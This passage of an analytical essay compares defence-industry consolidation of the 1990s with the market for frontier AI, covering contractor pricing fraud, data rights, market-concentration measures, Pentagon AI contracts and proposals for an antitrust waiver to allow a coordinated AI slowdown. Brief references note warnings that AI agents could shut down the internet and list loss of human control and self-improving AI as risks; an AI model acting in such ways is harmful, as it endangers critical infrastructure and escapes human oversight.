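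Raytheon already knew that the first contract was costing much less than planned. Its internal estimates put the profit at nearly 25% by mid-2012 and almost 32% by early 2013, but it did not share them with the Army. Because the contract had a fixed price, the Army did not see the lower costs in its bills, as it would have under a cost-plus contract.

The Army officials negotiating the second contract refused Raytheon's request to waive the certificate. In March 2013, when the company offered to certify the data only as of the previous October, they insisted on the current date. A company lawyer warned that nobody should sign without a new internal check of the data, and the contracts manager who had signed the first certificate refused to sign another. The manager's supervisor signed without the check and had a subordinate record the decision in an internal memo. Fraud accounted for $100.1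 million, or 16%, of the $618.9 million the Army paid.

In a second scheme, Raytheon overcharged the Air Force by about $11 million for running a radar site so remote that it paid its technicians large allowances to work there. While preparing a new contract in 2017, Raytheon employees considered cutting these allowances but priced the work as if they would continue. Unlike the old contract, the new one had a fixed price, so Raytheon kept the savings as profit.

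The Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* announced the outcome in October 2024, more than eleven years after the false certificate. Raytheon agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $146.8 million for the two schemes and $428 million in a civil settlement that also covered false cost data on many other contracts. The rest of the $950 million concerned bribery in Qatar and breaches of export rules. The department did not explain how the investigation began. A DCAA auditor assisted with the civil case, and a former employee who had filed a whistleblower suit received $4.2 million.

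Fines like these deter fraud only if a company is likely to be caught. Raytheon gained $111.2 million on the two contracts in the criminal case, and had to pay $258 million in total to return that sum and cover the criminal penalty. If those payments were the only consequences, a company that repeated the fraud would come out ahead on average as long as its chance of being caught was below 43%. The civil settlement, legal fees and damage to careers strengthen the deterrent, perhaps by a lot. But the evidence of such a fraud is mostly in the supplier's own files, so the chance of being caught may be low.

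### Why exclusion is a weak threat

The government can also bar a company from new federal contracts, either during an investigation (suspension) or for a fixed period, usually no more than three years (debarment). Existing contracts generally continue, and officials can make exceptions to the bar for a compelling reason.

The Justice Department referred Raytheon's admissions to the Pentagon so that officials could consider suspension or debarment. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, mentioned neither when it described the case in its quarterly report of July 2026, 21 months later. The outside monitor required by both criminal agreements had started work only that April. RTX sold $17.3 billion of goods and services to the US government in the first half of 2026, up from $16.0 billion a year earlier. The $580 million it paid to settle the pricing cases equals about six days of those sales. The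 company's business with the government clearly did not collapse, although some of that revenue came from contracts that a suspension would not have affected.

If the Pentagon barred Raytheon, the only maker of the Patriot, from contracts, the Army would have to do without new Patriots or grant an exception. Raytheon and the Army both know this, so Raytheon has little reason to fear exclusion from that market. If there were a second supplier, the Army could exclude Raytheon with consequences it might accept.

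In July 2003, the Air Force suspended three Boeing launch businesses because Boeing had obtained confidential Lockheed Martin documents during a launch competition. It moved seven launches to Lockheed Martin and kept the suspension in place for about twenty months. It could do this because Lockheed Martin also had a suitable rocket. After the two companies formed the United Launch Alliance in 2006, the same penalty would have left the Air Force with no way to launch its heavier satellites until SpaceX qualified years later. The case shows that officials will sometimes exclude a large prime contractor when they have an alternative, though one case cannot show how often.

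### Repairs that only the maker can do

A buyer that cannot see a supplier's costs can sometimes test the price by asking another company to do the work. For weapons, this requires technical data, such as drawings and repair manuals, and the legal right to share them. The Pentagon gets unlimited rights to data if the government paid for all of the development, and narrower rights if the company paid. Regardless of who paid, the law also gives it unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation and maintenance, except "detailed manufacturing or process data". The two categories overlap, because a mechanic may need to know how a part was made to repair it. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) suggests that Congress consider clarifying the rule.

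GAO studied five weapons programmes and found that a lack of data rights had left them dependent on single suppliers for some work. Officials said this could raise costs and slow repairs. GAO chose programmes with known problems, so its findings cannot show how common such dependence is.

One of the five was the F-35 fighter. In March 2023, F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions only about 55% of the time, and more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. GAO blamed several problems, including delays in setting up military repair depots and a lack of technical data and training. Breaking Defense (2023), reporting on GAO's findings, wrote that 73% of F-35 parts went back to their manufacturers for repair, although military depots could repair a part more than twice as fast. Parts went back mainly because the depots lacked capacity, so better data rights alone would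 not have solved the problem.

The Pentagon bears much of the blame. It had often preferred to let contractors maintain its weapons, which made technical data seem less necessary. In 2014, GAO recommended that the F-35 programme draw up a strategy for acquiring intellectual property. In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had neither decided how much of the contractor's work it wanted to take over nor obtained the data it would need. The programme released an intellectual property strategy in July 2025, and the armed services must take over management of F-35 maintenance by October 2027.

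Buying all the data at the start would be expensive, and GAO was told that some companies refuse to bid when the Pentagon asks for too much of their intellectual property. The Pentagon also has to decide what it needs years before the first repairs. It has the most leverage while several companies are still competing to design the weapon, because a bidder may offer better data rights to beat its rivals. Mergers probably do the most harm to later oversight at this stage, because they reduce the number of bidders. In its 2022 report, the Pentagon promised to consider intellectual property when choosing between bids.

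### Fewer suppliers and fewer officials

Mullins emphasises the government's loss of skilled buyers. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which buys weapons and services and manages the contracts, shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. Much of the pressure for cuts came from Congress. Duncan Hunter, who chaired a House subcommittee on procurement, complained in 1995 that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers". The House voted to cut 30,000 acquisition jobs within a year. The final law cut 15,000 and required the Pentagon to plan for a total reduction of up to 25%.

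Supplier mergers increase the number of prices that officials must check, and staff cuts leave fewer people to check them. Carril and Duggan's central estimate implies that a merger of two firms with 10% of a market each would increase spending without competing bids by about a sixth. If staff numbers also halved and total spending stayed the same, each official would have about 2.3 times as much to check, mostly because of the staff cuts.

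Spending on weapons also fell. Aerospace companies' sales to the Pentagon halved between 1987 and 1999 in constant dollars, so the workload of the remaining officials may not have grown much during the 1990s. There is clearer evidence of strain in later years. Mullins reports that the workforce grew by 21% between 2001 and 2015 while contract spending grew by 43%, so each official handled about 18% more money. In 2024 the Army's head of acquisition told Congress that contracting staff had doubled their workload during the pandemic and then had to handle aid to Ukraine. These figures cover the whole acquisition workforce, so they are only a rough guide to the number of people checking prices.

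Numbers also understate the loss of experience. Mullins describes a 1982 contract for supply, transport and other services at Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia. A Northrop company won the work by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees, but the contract ended up costing $600,000 more than using those employees would have. By the time it ended, the government no longer had the staff to compete for the next one. Cuts to its own workforce had locked the government into using contractors more than ten years before the dinner.

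The mergers of the 1990s created none of the three monopolies described above. Raytheon was making the Patriot before the mergers began, TransDigm gained its position by buying small parts makers, and Lockheed Martin beat Boeing in a competition for the F-35. More staff would not always have helped. The officers buying from TransDigm asked for cost data but needed a law to compel the company to provide it. The Army's negotiators asked Raytheon the right questions and received false answers.

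Better staffing might have helped most with the F-35, where the Pentagon was slow to plan what data it needed. The programme's contracts also had weak incentives, and GAO found that its office had paid bonuses for performance that did not match what the armed services required. The evidence that consolidation itself weakened auditing is therefore indirect. Consolidation made competition less common, so officials had to rely more on checks that Congress and the Pentagon were weakening for other reasons.

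### Whether large contractors are easier to audit

Large, long-standing contractors are in some ways the easiest suppliers to audit. They must maintain acceptable systems for accounting, estimating, purchasing and other tasks, and the Pentagon can withhold part of their payments if it finds serious weaknesses. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) keeps resident auditors at the sites of the largest contractors, who can get to know a company's books over many years. One review of an overhead rate can serve hundreds of contracts. Checking the same amount of spending at fifty small companies would take far more work.

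The cases above partly support this argument. Raytheon estimated the cost of each contract every quarter, which gave investigators a detailed record of what it knew when it signed the certificates. TransDigm's officials had only a rough idea of what a part cost, and many of its businesses could not separate their sales to the US government from their other sales.

Even when the records are good, a large contractor can contest an audit for more than a decade. In December 2013, a DCMA official demanded about $177 million from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, now part of RTX, for alleged overcharging between 2005 and 2012. The two sides disagreed about how to count the cost of parts supplied by the company's partners, and the company may well be right. An appeals board ruled largely for Pratt & Whitney in 2021, but in December 2025 a federal court reversed part of that ruling and sent the case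 back. By mid-2026 the interest on the claim had reached $222 million, and DCMA had filed two more claims over the same method for later years.

The argument also supports having large suppliers more than having few. Lockheed and Martin Marietta were both big enough to keep proper accounts before they merged. Their merger may have saved auditors some duplicate work, but it also left them with one fewer company to compare. An auditor can ask why one missile maker needs 30% more labour than another that makes a similar missile, but can compare a sole supplier only with its own past. Mergers also disrupt the accounts for a time, and in the 1990s they led to long delays in updating overhead rates.

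The exemptions of 2025 spare newcomers the cost of compliance systems that the primes already have. This should attract more bidders, and competition can then partly replace audits as a check on prices. The exemptions become risky if a newcomer drives out its rivals or becomes hard to replace. Commercial contracts and "other transaction" agreements generally fall outside the Cost Accounting Standards, so a company that works only under these can grow very large and still count as nontraditional. The Pentagon could then depend on a supplier, perhaps an AI developer, that has never had to disclose its costs.

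## How the market for frontier AI differs from the defence market of 1993

In 1993 the Pentagon bought most of what the big arms makers produced, and it was about to buy much less. Frontier AI developers have many customers besides the Pentagon and fast-growing sales, and the leading ones did not reach that position by buying their rivals. Each of these differences affects which findings from the 1990s apply to frontier AI.

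### The Pentagon as a small customer

Lockheed Martin earns about 70% of its revenue from the US government. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts the company's government share at 92.5%, probably because it includes foreign governments. AI developers earn a far smaller share of their revenue from governments, though the figures have to be pieced together from several sources.

Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic expected more than $150 million a year from defence contracts and more than $500 million from the whole public sector. Its head of public sector gave these figures to a court in March 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's stock market filing, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first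 nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion.

Dubach puts the government's share of OpenAI's revenue at 5% without explaining how he arrived at that figure. On 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, it would be about $650 million. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. For Google, the best available figure is an upper limit. The Pentagon's main cloud contract produced about $3.9 billion of orders in three years, shared among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Even if Google had received all of them, they would have averaged $1.3 billion a year, compared with 2024 revenue of about $350 billion at its parent company, Alphabet.

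| Supplier | Government sales per year | Total revenue per year | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin (US government) | about $50 billion | $71 billion | about 70% |
| Anthropic (Pentagon, as expected before the dispute) | $0.15 billion | about $50 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic (public sector, as expected before the dispute) | $0.5 billion | about $50 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI (government) | about $0.65 billion | about $40 billion | under 2% |
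| Google (the Pentagon's main cloud contract) | at most $1.3 billion | about $350 billion | under 0.4% |

These are rough estimates, and Google's leaves out its other government work. But OpenAI's share would have to be more than thirty times larger to match Lockheed Martin's, and the others' shares are even smaller.

These shares matter for Carril and Duggan's suggestion that buyer power kept prices level after the mergers. Suppose a supplier could overcharge by $20 million but would lose its Pentagon business if caught. At a profit margin of 10%, Lockheed Martin would risk about $5 billion of profit a year, while Anthropic would have risked $15 million, less than the overcharge.

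The Pentagon may still get a fair price, because it can often buy the same model as a bank or a law firm, and developers compete hard for those customers. The Patriot missile, by contrast, has no private customers. This protection is weaker for products supplied only to the military, such as a version for classified networks on specially negotiated terms, because there is no commercial price to compare them with.

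The government also has leverage that does not depend on its own purchases. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, more than ten times what it expected to sell to the Pentagon.

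Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and the threat remains. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The Pentagon has found the separation harder. Eight months after the ban, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the department had an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, which had been the first on its classified networks. In 1993 the Pentagon and its suppliers depended on each other, but an AI developer can become hard for the Pentagon to replace even if it barely needs the Pentagon's money.

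### Growing demand

The arms makers at the 1993 dinner had factories built for orders that were no longer coming, and merging let them close some. AI developers, by contrast, are short of computing capacity. Anthropic's profit margin narrowed in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing power. Its revenue for the first nine months was thirteen times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times that of a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal.

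The Pentagon's main argument for mergers does not currently apply to AI, because there are no half-empty plants to combine. AI companies also have less reason to sell themselves than defence divisions with shrinking order books, which needed buyers quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Very few companies could afford to buy either.

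But this could change quickly, because the developers have committed to spending on the assumption of further growth. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, roughly half of it due before 2031. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. If sales stopped growing, these companies would have to pay for data centres without enough customers to use them.

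The frontier AI market may therefore be closer to the defence industry of 1985, when contractors were still building plants for orders that later disappeared. If demand for AI fell sharply, developers would have the same case for merging to save overhead that defence contractors had in 1993, and a government worried about losing an important developer might accept it.

### Why so few companies train frontier models

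A developer pays to train a model before it sells anything, and the training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Each use then adds a further cost for computing power. If F is the cost of training, q the number of uses and c the computing cost of each use, the average cost per use is

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

A developer with more customers spreads its fixed costs (F) over more uses, so it can charge less or spend more on its next model. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper, found that these costs gave the market for the most advanced models a strong tendency towards concentration. (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses.) The published version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), is more cautious. It describes fierce competition among the leading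 companies and says economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration. INET's summary of the research, *Neural network effects*, counted 14 companies at the frontier in October 2024.

Growing demand does not necessarily make room for more developers. Suppose that customers' payments for AI, minus the cost of serving them, leave $60 billion a year for all developers together, and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $15 billion a year. The market can support at most four developers, and still only four if both amounts double. Price competition can also reduce that number. If a price war halves the $60 billion while the $15 billion cost stays the same, two of the four must leave or find investors willing to cover their losses.

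The strength of this effect depends on how much of a developer's spending is fixed. Anthropic's computing bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, but that figure covers both training and serving customers. The pressure towards concentration is severe if most of the bill comes from training, but modest if most of it comes from serving customers, because a smaller rival then pays nearly as little per use as a large one.

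Because concentration in AI has a different cause, the best study of the 1990s is also of limited use for understanding it. Carril and Duggan measured only concentration caused by mergers, so their estimates do not apply to a market that becomes concentrated because one developer's model is better or its rivals run out of money.

Competitors can also become tied together without merging, and a count of suppliers would miss these ties. Google competes with Anthropic, but it has also invested in the company, sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, and is one of its largest suppliers of computing power, under an agreement worth at least $121 billion.

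### How far other developers limit the leaders

The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as coding and reasoning rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Over the same period, its price index, adjusted for model quality, fell by nearly 80%. Customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use much more computing power than a chatbot answering a question.

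The OECD also counted the developers that offered the best performance available at some price. There were two three years ago and eight in 2026, and a model typically kept its place for only a few months. However, a developer can qualify with a cheap model of middling ability, so a customer who needs the most capable model may have fewer than eight developers to choose from.

Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting companies offer it on servers in the United States. The coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier Moonshot release. These models limit what the leaders can charge for abilities that are a few months old. A leader can charge a premium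 only for what its newest model does better, and it must keep paying for new models to keep that premium.

Chinese models do much less for the Pentagon's bargaining position. Before the department gave Anthropic a supply-chain label, it had reserved that label for companies such as Huawei that are tied to foreign adversaries, so it is unlikely to put a Chinese model in a targeting system. It could build on American open-weight models if good enough ones are available. The newest abilities are also the hardest to replace. Anthropic restricts one of its models to selected users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the OECD warns that such selective access can favour large established companies.

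Newcomers have risen much faster in AI than in defence. SpaceX reached a value of $1 billion seventeen years after the 1993 dinner. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue by the third quarter of 2026. But its first funding round raised $124 million, and its computing bill for that quarter was about eighty times as large. A company founded today would need far more money to follow the same path, unless it found a cheaper way to train.

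### What the concentration index depends on

US antitrust agencies regard a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI for AI models of 0.115, well below that threshold, using shares of activity on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send work to many companies' models. The largest supplier had 19% of that activity.

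Revenue gives a very different result. Google does not report how much it earns from its models, so take an illustrative market in which Anthropic has $17 billion of quarterly revenue, OpenAI has $10 billion and everyone else together has another $10 billion. The shares are about 46%, 27% and 27%. If the last share belongs to many tiny companies, the index is

$$0.46^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.28$$

If it all belongs to one company, the index is about 0.36. Either way, the market is highly concentrated. The calculation probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some similar sales.

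A third option is to count consumers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Google's Gemini and 5.4% Anthropic's Claude. These are not market shares, because people can use more than one, but rescaling the three figures to total 100%, as if they were the whole market, gives an index of 0.44.

| What is counted | HHI | Number of equal suppliers with the same HHI |
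|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer | 0.05 | 20 |
| Activity on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 0.115 | 9 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 (illustrative) | 0.28 to 0.36 | 3 to 4 |
| American users of three chatbots, 2026 forecast | 0.44 | 2 |
| Models released in 2026, by developer's country | 0.55 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows also come from Akimitsu. Counting releases gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as the most popular one. The 2026 country figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by July. It is high because nearly all the models come from the United States and China.

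OpenRouter's figures are the best guide to how easily software developers can switch models, but a poor guide to suppliers' revenue. A supplier that charges a tenth as much as a rival and handles twice the work earns a fifth as much. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, and large companies often buy directly from model developers, bypassing OpenRouter.

The Pentagon's market differs somewhat from all of these, because it needs a model that it trusts, that runs on classified networks and that comes on terms it accepts. If three developers met those conditions and had equal shares, the index would be 0.33, however many cheap models were available to everyone else. As with missiles in the 1990s, counting only the suppliers that meet the buyer's needs better shows how much choice the buyer has.

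### Who draws the comparison with defence

Dubach, a commentator on economics and technology, expects AI developers to become dependent on defence as Lockheed did, but faster. He thinks access to classified networks and government-funded computing power will make them dependent even without mergers. As evidence of the Pentagon's financial influence, he compared its request for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026 with Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. Anthropic has since taken in more than that in a single quarter. Even Palantir, his model for what AI developers will become, now depends less on government, which provided 53.7% of its revenue in 2025, down from 58.2% in 2021.

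He is more convincing about what happens once a developer's product is inside classified systems. A security clearance takes an average of 243 days, and secret work requires separate staff and buildings, so the first developer to have these in place is hard to displace. This lock-in could leave the Pentagon dependent on a company that earns almost all its money from other customers.

Toh and Mullins, by contrast, see the government's dependence on AI companies as the latest result of a shift that had begun by the end of the 1970s, in which the government gave up much of its ability to develop and maintain technology and to manage its purchase. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir owns and licenses to the military although taxpayers paid for its development. They want the government to accept the initial cost and inefficiency of rebuilding its own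 expertise, starting with the data systems that military AI relies on, while still buying commercial technology.

The differences between the two markets weaken their argument less than Dubach's, because it does not assume that AI developers need the Pentagon's money. It is also less about concentration, since a Pentagon without its own experts would have trouble judging what it was renting even if there were twenty equally good developers.

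Other writers give reasons to doubt the comparison without addressing it directly. Akimitsu argues that the debate about competition in AI focuses on developers, even though the most concentrated markets are for the chips, manufacturing equipment and minerals they rely on. If he is right, the suppliers of those inputs resemble the defence primes more closely than the developers do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how the Pentagon's innovation unit had to change its contracts to suit Silicon Valley's companies, whereas in 1993 it was the arms makers that had to adapt.

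## Whether the US government is encouraging concentration among AI developers

In 1993 William Perry showed contractors a chart indicating that the Pentagon could keep only one or two makers of most kinds of equipment. Pentagon officials now want more AI suppliers than they used to have. But the government also influences the number of developers through competition law, merger review and safety rules, where its record is more mixed.

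### Contracts with several developers at once

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to develop AI agents for intelligence, business and combat tasks, under contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon paid OpenAI the full amount in one year, that would be about 0.5% of the company's current annual revenue of roughly $40 billion. Awards of this size are very unlikely to decide which of the leading developers survive.

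| Date | Arrangement | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Contracts worth up to $200 million each | Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work | Google |
| May 2026 | Agreements for classified networks | SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle |
| August 2026 | Two more models on GenAI.mil | OpenAI (ChatGPT) and SpaceX (Grok), alongside Google |

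The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies. Some news reports list seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the eight were still settling their contracts, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, if anything.

Only three of the Pentagon's eight suppliers develop leading proprietary models: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computing infrastructure on which other companies' models run. Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, offer models that customers can run themselves.

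The Pentagon has moved away from relying on a single AI supplier. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" for its classified work and that this had been a mistake regardless of its dispute with the supplier, Anthropic. He wanted several models because the lead changes every month, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon's unclassified platform also went from one supplier to three, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

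The Pentagon has therefore spread its AI work among more suppliers, even though it excluded Anthropic, one of the best developers. Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September. He had an interest in describing the move as a success, but even a difficult switch between AI suppliers is much faster than replacing a fighter or a rocket.

Access to several models is also less useful if the platform restricts what people can do with them. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude. The official blamed the platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email.

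These agreements could eventually reduce the number of competitors. Approved companies gain experience with secret networks, and military staff build their work around the approved models, which makes it harder for later entrants to compete. Reflection's presence on the list is a small sign that newcomers can still get in. A young company may also gain more from the Pentagon's approval than from its money. In the Air Force experiment by Howell and colleagues, winning an open award made later venture capital investment much more likely, which should matter far more to a start-up than to OpenAI.

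### The request for an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He wanted the government to mediate, or at least allow, safety cooperation between competitors, and thought some of their conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

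Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, prices would rise much as if they had agreed to raise them. An agreement to delay better AI models could harm customers in a similar way. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), described how competition may push developers to neglect safety, while fear of antitrust enforcement deters them from the joint testing and information sharing that could help.

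Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not expect to need a waiver and cited the airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety purposes, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. His comparison works well for sharing test results but poorly for an agreed slowdown, because permission for airlines to warn each other about a faulty part would not cover an agreement to run fewer flights.

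On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They asked for an injunction and three times their losses. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not on internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

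The consumers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, so the case may depend on whether the companies agreed to anything. Executives can each conclude that development is too fast and say so in public without promising each other to slow down. Even a weak lawsuit gives other companies a reason to avoid such discussions unless the law becomes clearer.

The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, declined to take a position before consulting the rest of the administration. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the blunter phrase in its title to the administration, meaning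 that the companies wanted to protect their businesses from challengers. It describes their request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei had described a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the companies were asking for.

Critics outside the government were harsher. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

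The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert said that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Another doubted that the law allows courts to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

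The guidance these experts want is missing. The FTC and the Justice Department's guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, are no longer in force. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

### What the Senate bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to create an exemption on 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay. Just Security published an article that supports the bill and compares it with a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Under the bill, developers could, for example, act together against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of their models.

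The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about threats and also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. The risks that could justify such an agreement include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways likely to cause these harms.

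Companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction before they began. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The department would keep the notices confidential, so customers and competitors might never learn of an agreement. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose.

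The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Once they had proved it, harm to competition alone would not be enough to stop the agreement. The law would settle the question that troubled the Chamber's expert by putting safety ahead of competition in a limited class of cases.

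The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct the bill would not protect. However, the bill's explicit ban on these practices applies only to its clause on sharing information and assistance. Even outside that clause, a price agreement would almost certainly fail the bill's test of purpose. A joint refusal to supply certain customers with a dangerous model is a harder case, because it could be both a genuine safety measure and a boycott.

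The bill contains no exemption for mergers. Its definition of "assistance" covers competitors lending each other staff, data and computers for security work, but a merger would also combine their prices, profits and unrelated products, so it could not meet the bill's purpose test. Representative Bob Latta offered similar protection in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, though his text refers to exchanging information to coordinate strategies, not to making agreements. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

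### Why permission to coordinate differs from permission to merge

A merger puts two companies under one owner and is hard to undo, whereas companies that coordinate a pause stay separate, can leave the agreement, and may still compete on price and service. Signing such an agreement would not immediately change the HHI, which is calculated from market shares, and the index would not reflect any competition the companies gave up. This is one reason to watch agreements as well as market shares.

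If the leading developers agreed to stop improving their models for six months, smaller competitors outside the agreement could catch up. Chinese developers of open-weight models, who are some months behind, would have the most to gain. A voluntary pause would therefore be a poor way to build a monopoly, unless new rules also held these competitors back. Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption is more convincing than an objection to a pause alone.

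Slower development could also change how many developers the market can support. In the earlier example, $60 billion a year supported four developers at a cost of $15 billion each. If a slowdown cut that cost to $10 billion, the market could support six. But customers might also pay a smaller premium for models that had stopped improving. If the $60 billion fell to $40 billion, the market would again support only four.

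As in other industries, executives who meet regularly to discuss when to release their models also learn about each other's costs and plans, which makes it easier to avoid competing on price. The Senate bill addresses this by requiring companies that receive information to limit its use for other purposes, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether they complied.

### Mergers, partnerships and hired teams

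No two leading American AI developers have merged, so the authorities have not had to judge an AI equivalent of Lockheed's merger with Martin Marietta. The largest combination so far joined SpaceX and xAI, both controlled by Elon Musk, in early 2026. The government did not stop it, and by May SpaceX was on the Pentagon's list for classified networks.

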